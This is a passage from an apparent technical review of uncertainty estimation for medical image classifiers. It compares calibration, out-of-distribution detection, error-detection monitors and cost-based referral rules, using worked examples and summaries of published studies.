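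*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) objects to log-likelihood for a more practical reason. Researchers often compared uncertainty methods by their log-likelihood and squared error on the UCI datasets, which are small tables with between 4 and 16 input variables. The paper argues that some methods "overfit" their uncertainty to these tables, and the methods did rank differently on photographs of retinas. This objection is mostly to the datasets, and it gives no reason to distrust log-likelihood on a large, realistic test set, as long as the patients resemble those in the test set.

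Metrics averaged over a population can hide uncertainty about individual patients. *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records* notes that changing only the random seed can alter the risk a network predicts for a patient. In its experiments, these differences were sometimes large enough to change the best decision, but neither log-likelihood nor calibration error for the whole population captured them.

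### No option for "none of these"

A softmax classifier whose only classes are melanoma and nevus has no output for a lesion that is neither. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) observe in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes". Its probabilities add up to one and depend only on the differences between the logits. If both logits fall by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, although low logits for every class might be a sign that the input resembles none of them.

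Dhamija and colleagues describe an early remedy, which adds a constant to the denominator:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities of the known classes can now add up to less than one, and the remainder serves as the probability of "none of these". The table shows three invented lesions, with a = 0.

| Logits (melanoma, nevus) | Melanoma, ordinary softmax | Melanoma, with the constant | None of these |
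|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.0001 |
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| −7, −9 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The extra option lets the network answer "none of these" but doesn't teach it when to do so. If every training photograph shows a melanoma or a nevus, a model minimises log loss by always putting the probability of "none of these" close to zero. Engineers can fill a background class with examples of other things, but they can collect only a small part of what might turn up. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as the background class, then tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. The network assigned most of them to the background, but still gave many a high probability of being a digit.

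### When a confident answer is worse than none

With the losses used earlier (9 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.45 for a referral), a patient with a reported risk below 5% goes home. Suppose a patient has a rare skin cancer that was absent from the training data, and the model reports a 1% probability of melanoma. That figure might be right, since the patient does not have melanoma. If the untreated cancer does as much harm as a missed melanoma, the loss is 9, which is 20 times the loss from a referral. Flagging patients like this one for referral is therefore worthwhile if, among those who would otherwise go home, more than one in 20 has a disease this serious.

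Another advantage of giving no answer is that someone looks at the case. Massachusetts General Hospital (2023) uses the term "unsafe prediction failure" for wrong predictions that come with no sign of doubt. A doctor who receives one has no particular reason to check it. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs in MRI scans and receives a scan of a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. They think the model should report high uncertainty so that a person examines the scan.

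A model can also misdiagnose a common condition. Bradley Malin, whom Vanderbilt University Medical Center quotes on AI for pathology, points out that a hospital's way of collecting and staining tissue can lead a model to "arrive confidently at a mistaken conclusion". The disease may well be one the model was trained to recognize, but on slides that look different.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

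Flagging unfamiliar inputs would matter less if networks automatically became less confident on them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) call low confidence far from the data "a minimal requirement for any classifier" and prove that ReLU networks, a very common kind, do not meet it.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why. Its logit is a weighted sum of the input values, w · x, and the probability of the first class is

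$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

An input with a logit of 2 receives a probability of 0.88. Multiplying every input value by five raises the logit to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. The classifier is now almost certain, even though the input may lie far outside the training data. A temperature of 2 would halve the logit and lower the probability to 0.993, but scaling the original input by ten instead of five would raise the probability back to 0.99995.

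The same thing happens in networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Each unit is linear on either side of zero. The network as a whole therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one of them never returns to it. If someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α, it passes through some of the regions and eventually stays in one for good. From then on the logit for class k is

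$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The gap between the top logit and any other grows in proportion to α, and the top probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition, and it holds for almost every direction.

The theorem is less worrying for photographs than it sounds, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also measured a digit classifier's average confidence on images with ordinary pixel values. It was 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise. Confidence fell as the images looked less like digits, whereas the theorem might suggest that it would rise. The letters were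 the more serious problem for this classifier, since they resemble its training data.

Laboratory results have no such firm limits. A glucose value in milligrams per decilitre is about 18 times the same value in millimoles per litre, so a mix-up of units can make one variable far too high or too low. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the analysis to cases where a single variable becomes extreme, with hospital data in mind. It covers both single networks and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks. Under similar conditions, every common measure of uncertainty the paper examines, including disagreement among ensemble members, settles at a fixed level as the variable grows.

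Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such measures can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. This goes somewhat further than their theorem, because uncertainty can level off at a high value. If three members of an ensemble are certain of melanoma far from the data and two are certain of nevus, the average probability of melanoma stays at 0.6 and the disagreement stays high, so a detector would flag the input. It would not flag the input if all five agreed. Under the theorem, uncertainty is not guaranteed to keep rising with distance, but whether a detector works then depends on how diverse the ensemble is. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots, an ensemble trained to be diverse had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty.

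High confidence far from the training data depends on the network's architecture, not on log loss alone. Hein and colleagues also proved a result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classes receive nearly equal probabilities. A ReLU network trained with the same log loss on the same data typically becomes highly confident there.

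The ReLU result also applies less well to newer designs that use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread and so largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove for idealised, infinitely wide networks that one such layer anywhere keeps the expected output bounded for all inputs. When they trained small networks on simple curves, the ordinary ones continued the last trend in the data indefinitely, while those with a layer norm levelled off. However, their results concern the prediction of numbers, and a classifier with bounded outputs can still be overconfident, since a logit capped at 10 allows a probability of 0.99995.

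### A digit classifier and the letter B

It seems natural to want a classifier to be as uncertain as possible on any strange input. Dhamija and colleagues train for this with a loss that, for an unknown input, is lowest when every known class gets equal probability, since "we know nothing about what classes it relates to". If the known classes were the ten digits, each would get 10%.

But suppose a classifier of handwritten digits receives a mark that looks like the letter B. If it came from a form that allows only digits, it is most likely an 8. It might be a 1 and a 3 squeezed together, but it is very unlikely to be a 2. Giving every digit the same probability would discard this information. If nine in ten such marks are badly written eights, a model that assigns 90% to 8 and divides the rest equally among the other digits has an expected log loss of 0.54, compared with 2.30 for a model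 that assigns 10% to every digit. Some of the predictions behind the average confidence of 0.82 on letters are therefore probably reasonable, because an O looks like a 0 and an S like a 5.

This is a good objection to expressing ignorance as equal probabilities, but a weaker one to using a separate flag. On a number plate that mixes letters and digits, the same mark may be a B, in which case no digit is correct. A system could report a 30% probability that the mark is a digit and a 90% probability that, if it is a digit, it is an 8. The reader would still learn which digit the mark most resembles. Similarly, a dermatologist might like to know that an unfamiliar lesion looks more like a melanoma than a nevus, provided the system also reports that it may be neither.

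The example shows that how unusual an input is cannot by itself determine how uncertain a model should be. The pixels are identical on the form and on the number plate, but the right amount of doubt depends on what the writer could have meant. A data set of digits doesn't contain that information.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian might say that the whole argument is about bad probabilities, and that good ones would already express ignorance. Ordinary training selects a single set of weights w. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions of all plausible weights, in proportion to how well they fit the training data D and a prior belief about them:

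$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Plausible networks must make similar predictions near the training data. Elsewhere their predictions can differ, which makes the average prediction less confident. If the range of hypotheses is wide enough and includes the possibility of an unknown condition, no separate flag should be necessary.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that part of this works for two-class networks. They give the weights a bell-shaped distribution around their trained values. If the logit at an input has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately that of a smaller logit:

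$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}$$

In the linear example, the mean logit is 2. Suppose its variance is 1, so the probability at the original input is 0.84 instead of 0.88. Scaling the input by five multiplies the mean by 5 and the variance by 25, and the probability rises only to 0.95. The probability never exceeds 0.96 at any scale, because the numerator and denominator eventually grow at the same rate.

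A limit of 0.96 is much better than 0.99995, but it is still too high for an input the model knows little about. A variance of 4 would lower the limit to 0.83, but it would also lower the probability at the original input to 0.78, where the data may well support 0.88. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, acknowledges that Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident far from the data. It adds infinitely many features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, so z falls to zero and each class gets a probability of 50%, while predictions near the data do not change.

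D'Angelo and Henning doubt that Bayesian reasoning by itself makes a model flag unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model class with only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once the training data have shown which one is right, a correct Bayesian calculation leaves no uncertainty, so the model flags nothing, even for inputs far from any observation. With a richer set of hypotheses, the result depends on the prior. Under some priors, uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near observed examples, so the remaining uncertainty measures how unfamiliar an input is. They found that the priors implied by common ReLU architectures do not have this property, even when they did the Bayesian calculation exactly.

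They also argue that a prior that helps prediction can make detection worse. In one of their experiments, where the data followed a repeating wave, a prior that assumed repetition had about half the squared error of a general-purpose prior on test data (0.014 versus 0.029). But it also left the model confident far outside the observed range, where the general-purpose prior gave high uncertainty. The training data can't show whether the wave continues there. If it does, the confidence is justified, just as it is reasonable to read a B on a digits-only form as an 8.

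The Bayesian reply is therefore correct in principle, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the hypotheses and prior. If every hypothesis divides its probability between melanoma and nevus, so does their average, which can do no better for a keratosis than 50% each. An ambiguous mole may get the same result. But the plausible networks all give melanoma about 50% for the mole, whereas for the keratosis half of them might give it 99% and the other half 1%. To use that difference, a Bayesian system has to report the disagreement as well as the average, and a hospital has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a referral.

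## The case for detecting errors directly or combining both signals

It makes little difference to a patient whether the model was wrong because the mole was ambiguous or because the condition was unknown to the model. Some researchers therefore reject the choice between calibration and OOD detection. Some of them want a monitor that detects wrong predictions, whatever their cause. Others estimate the risk from each cause separately and add the two before deciding on a referral.

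### Wrong predictions as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. If y(x) is the true label of input x, the scope is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = y(x)\}$$

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection means detecting inputs outside a particular model's scope, which are those the model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. Another network trained on the same photographs would make different mistakes and so have a different scope. Whether an input is OOD, by contrast, depends only on the training data.

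A photograph from a new camera may be OOD and still get the right diagnosis, so flagging it would waste a doctor's time. If the model labels an ordinary mole a melanoma, an OOD detector isn't designed to flag the error, because the image resembles the training data. Guérin and colleagues also argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary when only the appearance of the images changes, though they acknowledge that the boundary is clearer for new classes. They brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the brightness increased. It is hard to say at which step the pictures became OOD, but anyone with the labels can check whether a prediction is right.

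They tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They paired each of three familiar data sets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with distorted images and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to cause errors. They tested two networks on each of the 27 pairings. They simulated the perfect detector by flagging every image from the unfamiliar set and no others. With new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The share was lower for distortions and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

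A figure near 93% depends on how common the new classes are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition missing from the model's training data, and the model misdiagnoses 10% of the other 980. It makes 118 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 20 of them, or 17%. If 500 of the patients had such conditions, the same detector would catch 500 of 550 errors, or 91%. A test set with many unfamiliar images can therefore make OOD detection look much more useful than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

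Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they were judged on catching errors or OOD inputs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, flags an input if the network's internal activations fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training examples. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD inputs. Building the boxes only from training images that the network classified correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

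Perfect OMS detection is impossible when cases are ambiguous. In a two-class problem, a monitor that flagged every error and nothing else could correct the model by switching the flagged answers, and the two together would be a perfect classifier. If 40% of lesions that look like a certain mole are melanomas, no monitor can identify from the photograph alone which ones the model has misdiagnosed. At best, it can assign the answer "nevus" a 40% chance of error, which a calibrated classifier already does. OMS detection is therefore more useful for evaluating monitors than for building them. Guérin and colleagues also describe it as an evaluation setting, and note that most OOD detectors can be used for it unchanged.

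### Failure detection compared with softmax confidence

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, similarly object that several research fields claim to detect a classifier's failures but test for different things. Misclassification researchers usually test only on familiar data, while OOD detection researchers usually test only on new classes and reward a detector for accepting familiar inputs even if the classifier gets them wrong.

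Their proposed measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it also improves when the classifier makes fewer errors. For example, ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability of the true class, ranked errors on CIFAR-100 better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower (0.067, compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet), so it left fewer undetected errors on average.

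Jaeger and colleagues tested published methods and found none that beat simple softmax confidence (MSP) across the full range of data sets and shifts. Methods from OOD research did best only on new classes from very different data sets. The table compares MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in the network's internal representation, using a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 for both.

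| Test images | AURC × 1,000, MSP | AURC × 1,000, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Familiar classes, corrupted images | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| New classes from another photograph collection | 208 | 185 |

Jaeger and colleagues excluded errors on familiar images from the tests with new classes, which if anything helped the OOD detectors. Based on these figures, a hospital that expected mostly known conditions, sometimes in poor photographs, would do better with MSP.

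AURC depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so this result does not quite favour calibration. Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration as a separate task, and they criticise log-likelihood for mixing ranking and calibration in a single number. They also found that limited numerical precision can make MSP look worse than it is. At the usual 32 bits, about 82% of the transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 were affected by rounding to exactly 1, which erased their ranking. At 64 bits, the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions rose from 0.86 to 0.95. Temperature scaling before the softmax also reduces the problem.

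### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried several monitors together on a network that locates the runway in landing images. One monitor checked the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is meant to work in, by comparing the aircraft's position and angle with fixed limits. An OOD monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (how varied the pixels are). An OMS monitor, similar to Outside-the-Box, examined the network's internal activations.

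The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives results as percentages of all images, except for the last column, which can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
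| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught nearly half of the errors. But they also rejected about 41% of all images, and the error rate on the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than rejecting the same number of images at random. The OMS monitor was more selective, and the classifier had got almost 38% of the images it rejected wrong.

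On corrupted images, the OOD monitor caught far more errors than the OMS monitor. With a little random noise, the network misclassified 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor caught essentially all of these errors, while the OMS monitor caught about one in eight. But the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, including almost all of those the network got right. In light fog, the network was wrong on only 22% of the images the OOD monitor rejected, slightly below the overall error rate of 24%.

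Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. They would run the OOD monitor first and leave finer decisions to the OMS monitor. Their OOD monitor is deliberately simple, so a better one might reject fewer good images. They acknowledge that the current false alarm rate is too high for safety-critical use.

### A referral rule that uses both signals

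Decision theory offers a way to combine the signals without choosing a separate cut-off for each. Let q be the probability that an input belongs to no known class, and let p be the probability of the top class if the input does belong to a known one. An answer can be wrong because the model chose the wrong known class, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p), or because the condition is unknown, which has probability q. If these mistakes cost e and u, and a referral costs r, the system should refer the case if

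$$(1-q)(1-p)\,e + q\,u > r$$

If q is zero, this is Chow's rule. Suppose q is 0.04, p is 0.98, both mistakes cost 100 and a referral costs 5. The expected cost of a wrong known class is 0.96 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.92, and that of an unknown condition is 0.04 × 100 = 4. Each is below 5, so a hospital that checked the two risks separately would not refer the case. But their sum is 5.92, which is more than the cost of a referral, so the system should refer it.

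Solving the inequality for q gives a cut-off that depends on how confident the model is:

$$q > \frac{r - (1-p)\,e}{u - (1-p)\,e}$$

| Top-class probability p | Refer if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.99 | 4.0% |
| 0.98 | 3.1% |
| 0.97 | 2.1% |
| 0.96 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

Combining both signals in one rule has only a limited advantage over using two separate rules. Suppose a hospital refers a case if p is below 0.95 or q is above 0.05. In the cases it answers, each risk adds at most 5 to the expected cost, so the total is at most 10, twice the cost of a referral. Leaving out one signal can be much worse. If the hospital uses only p, it answers a case with p at 0.98 and q at 0.5, at an expected cost of 51. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having good estimates of both probabilities rather than from how the hospital combines them.

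Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form. In their notation, the system should reject an input x if

$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1-p) + c_{out}\, \frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

The fraction compares how often inputs like x occur among unfamiliar cases and among familiar ones. The constants reflect the costs, the share of unfamiliar cases and the number of referrals the hospital can afford. If π is the share of unfamiliar cases, the odds q/(1 − q) equal π/(1 − π) times this fraction. Dividing the earlier inequality by 1 − q then gives

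$$(1-p)\,e + (u-r)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > r$$

The two rules differ slightly because Narasimhan and colleagues penalize a referral only when the case is familiar. Their rule becomes Chow's rule if accepting an unfamiliar case carries no penalty. With another choice of constants, it does not depend on p and becomes a pure OOD detector.

They also show why perfect probabilities for the known classes are not enough. Suppose a lesion has a 90% chance of being a keratosis, 9% a melanoma and 1% a nevus. A classifier that knows only melanoma and nevus should report a 90% probability of melanoma, because melanoma is nine times as likely as nevus. For a second lesion, which cannot be a keratosis, it might correctly report 55%. MSP then ranks the first lesion as the safer case to answer, even though it is probably a keratosis. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some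 situations no fixed cut-off on MSP reproduces the best decisions.

### Learning about unknown cases

The rule needs q, which nobody can calculate from the training data alone. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove this in *SCOD*. They first show that the best way to select cases adds the expected loss on a familiar input to a multiple of the same fraction, so neither signal is generally enough by itself. They then show that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to get close to this rule, however many examples it has.

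An OOD detector trained only on familiar data can still work, but it must rely on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. For example, two clinics might use identical training photographs but receive different unknown conditions, one resembling melanomas and the other resembling moles. Any method that sees only the training photographs will give both clinics the same rule, although they need different ones.

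Franc and colleagues propose using inputs recorded after deployment, which contain both familiar and unfamiliar cases and don't need to be labelled. An engineer trains a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the original training data, and uses its output to estimate the fraction in the rule. Suppose lesions of a certain appearance make up 1% of the training data but 3% of the recorded cases, and 10% of the recorded cases are unknown conditions. Known conditions with this appearance then make up 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% of the recorded cases, so about 70% of the recorded lesions with this appearance are unknown conditions.

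A hospital could collect such recordings easily, but they would contain only the unknown conditions that have already appeared. A new camera would also make some images more common than they were in the training data, so the method might treat ordinary moles photographed with it as unknown conditions.

### Unified uncertainty calibration

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also want one set of probabilities that covers both the known classes and "none of these". They object to the "reject or classify" arrangement because the detector doesn't account for how easy an input is to classify, and may reject an obvious melanoma for being slightly unusual. The detector also accepts or rejects with total confidence, so when it rejects a familiar case, the true label gets a probability of zero and the log loss is infinite. They also object that the arrangement has no way to correct an unfamiliarity score that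 grows too slowly or too quickly.

Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, needs only familiar labelled data. In a held-out set, the engineer relabels the 5% of inputs with the highest unfamiliarity scores as "none of these". The engineer then fits a curve that turns the unfamiliarity score into an extra logit, minimising log loss on the relabelled set. A softmax over all the logits gives the final probabilities. The extra logit adds a term to the softmax denominator, like the constant that Dhamija and colleagues describe, but this term changes with the input.

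Suppose a lesion has logits of 4 for melanoma and 0 for nevus. With an extra logit of 1, the probabilities are 94% for melanoma, 2% for nevus and 5% for "none of these". If the lesion looked stranger and the extra logit were 5, the probabilities would be 27%, 0.5% and 73%. Under reject-or-classify, the probability of melanoma would stay at 98% until the unfamiliarity score reached the threshold, then drop to zero.

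Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested the method on ImageNet with four unfamiliarity scores. With a score based on the largest logit, the system wrongly classified 48.3% of far-OOD images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, down from 51.8%. On NINCO, a set of near-OOD images, the share fell from 77.2% to 75.0%. The error rate on familiar test images rose slightly, from 25.2% to 25.4%, while the calibration error on them fell from 6.2% to 5.6%. Calibration improved in most tests, but with a score based on nearest neighbours, the calibration error on artistic pictures of familiar objects rose from 54.5% to 57.4%.

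The choice of unfamiliarity score mattered much more than the combination method. With the reject-or-classify method and a Mahalanobis score, the system wrongly classified only 30.8% of the NINCO images, though its error rate on familiar test images was 34.1%. Unified calibration changed these figures by at most half a percentage point.

When the signals are combined through a softmax, a large class logit can also outweigh the detector's score. If the melanoma logit in the example were 10 instead of 4, an extra logit of 5 would give "none of these" a probability of less than 1%. This is dangerous because logits can grow large on inputs far from the training data, as the ReLU results showed. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz recognise the problem and suggest an unfamiliarity score that grows faster than the logits. The cost rule avoids this weakness if q is estimated separately, since a q above 5% leads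 to a referral in the earlier example even if p is 1.

The relabelling also means the method's probability for "none of these" may not equal q. The engineer fits the method to data in which 5% of cases have that label, and those cases are all actually familiar. If 20% of a clinic's patients had unknown conditions, the reported probabilities might be much too low, and someone would have to correct them before using them in the cost rule.

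### Two scores and two thresholds

A simpler way to combine the signals is to accept a prediction only if both scores pass their own thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, call this double scoring and propose two measures for it. DS-F1 rewards a system for accepting many correct predictions and few wrong ones. In this measure, precision is the share of accepted cases that are familiar and correctly classified, and recall is the number of such cases divided by the number of all familiar cases. The score is the harmonic mean of the two for the best pair of thresholds:

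$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\text{thresholds}} \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage of familiar cases, so DS-AURC finds the lowest risk any pair achieves at each level of coverage and averages those risks. Accepting any OOD input counts as an error.

Li and colleagues used MSP as one score and tried a range of OOD detectors as the other. The table compares MSP alone with their best result from adding a detector, on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images.

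| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AURC × 1,000, MSP alone | DS-AURC × 1,000, best pair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 203 | 196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 368 | 313 | 15% |
| ImageNet | Near-OOD | 241 | 226 | 6% |
| ImageNet | Far-OOD | 98 | 77 | 21% |

The added detector helped much more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. In a skin clinic, it would probably help most with photographs of the wrong thing and least with unknown skin conditions. The same benchmark included the rule from Narasimhan and colleagues, with ready-made scores in place of the true probabilities. The rule did about as well as MSP or slightly better on CIFAR-100, and slightly worse on ImageNet. A rule that is optimal with exact probabilities may therefore offer little benefit when the estimates are rough.

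Training can improve one signal at the expense of the other. CutMix is a training method that pastes patches of one image onto another and mixes their labels. On CIFAR-100, it slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but it made MSP worse at identifying errors on familiar images. Li and colleagues conclude from their joint measures that ordinary training was better overall, but the result depends on the detector. With a nearest-neighbour detector, CutMix did better than ordinary training on far-OOD data (a DS-AURC of 0.312 against 0.335, where lower is better) but worse on near-OOD data (0.217 against 0.197).

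The new measures are also optimistic. A pair of thresholds can always match a single one, because setting the second threshold low enough gives it no effect. DS-F1 can therefore never be worse than the ordinary score for either signal alone, and even a useless second signal could raise it by chance. Li and colleagues call DS-AURC an "optimistic bound" because it uses the test data to choose the best thresholds at every level of coverage.

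To check the effect, they chose thresholds on a mix of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and applied those thresholds to a mix of CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. The scores below are percentages.

| Signals used | Thresholds from the first mixture | Best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| OOD score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both signals still gave the best result, which is evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from the choice of measure. But it improved on the better single signal by only 1.1 points, while not knowing the right thresholds lowered the result by 5.9 points. The best threshold for MSP was 0.93 on the first mixture and 0.37 on the second.

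Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this difficulty on a larger scale, with 24 combinations of data set, network and monitor and nine kinds of threat. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on familiar images together with examples of the threat they would later test. Adding a broad mixture of other threats did not make up for missing examples of that threat. If the threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone generally worked better. Some of the tuning was also unstable, and when the researchers used the ordinary F1 score, 116 of 864 experiments produced a monitor that rejected every test image.

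The cost rule avoids this search because its cut-offs follow from the costs of errors and referrals, but it still depends on an accurate q. With p at 0.98 and the costs used earlier, a system that estimates q at 1% will answer, because the estimated cost of answering is only 2.98. If q is actually 10%, the expected cost is 11.8, more than twice that of a referral.

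## Whether calibration survives a change in the data

Advocates of calibration and advocates of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection agree that a model can be well calibrated on patients like those in its training data. They disagree about what happens when a hospital buys a new camera or starts to see different patients. If calibration fails then, the probabilities mislead doctors when they most need them, so advocates of OOD detection prefer a warning to a probability. Advocates of calibration reply that some changes leave every input looking ordinary, in which case only a corrected probability can help.

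The earlier example of 100 lesions shows why calibration may not hold on new data. A temperature of 2 turned a raw confidence of 0.988 into 0.90, which matched the model's accuracy on those lesions. Suppose the model is just as confident on images from a new camera but gets only 75% of them right. The engineer would need a temperature of 4, which turns 0.988 into 0.75, but could not discover this from the old validation images.

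### Early evidence from distorted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under data shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) across these distortions.

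| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse as the distortions became more severe, whatever the method. Temperature scaling helped, but on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions the ECE was still 0.18 or more. On a third data set, of advertisement clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse there, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. They concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

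### Calibration across hospitals and scanners

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes a hospital faces. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore studied real changes in eight image collections, four of them medical, using 420 models that they trained.

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
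|---|---|---|
| Abnormal findings on chest X-rays | One large collection | 25,000 images from another collection |
| Grading of diabetic eye disease | One large collection | Two collections from other countries |
| Breast density on mammograms | One type of scanner | Other scanners, and a different image type from the first |
| Tumour tissue on slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

The other four contain everyday images, with changes such as new locations or sketches instead of photographs. In all eight, the shifted images still belong to the known classes, so the results do not cover unknown conditions such as the keratosis.

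Some of the methods change how the network trains. Label smoothing softens the labels, so in the two-class setting used here, a melanoma counts as 97.5% melanoma and 2.5% nevus. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities. Before any correction to their outputs, networks trained from scratch with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight collections. On two collections, their ECE was half that of ordinary training. But once the researchers applied a correction such as temperature scaling, no training method was consistently better than ordinary log loss.

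A small change to the correction helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten validation images, labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, and then fitted the correction as usual. For single models trained from scratch, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight collections, even though the textures have nothing to do with X-rays or mammograms.

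Suppose the engineer adds ten pictures of textures to the example of 100 lesions and labels the textures 50% melanoma and 50% nevus. If the model's raw confidence on each texture is 0.988, the temperature that minimises log loss rises from 2 to about 2.5. Suppose also that the model is less accurate on images from a new camera.

| | Accuracy, old camera | Accuracy, new camera | Confidence without textures | Confidence with textures |
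|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lesions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 30 lesions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 lesions | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ECE, old camera | | | 0 | 0.044 |
| ECE, new camera | | | 0.090 | 0.046 |

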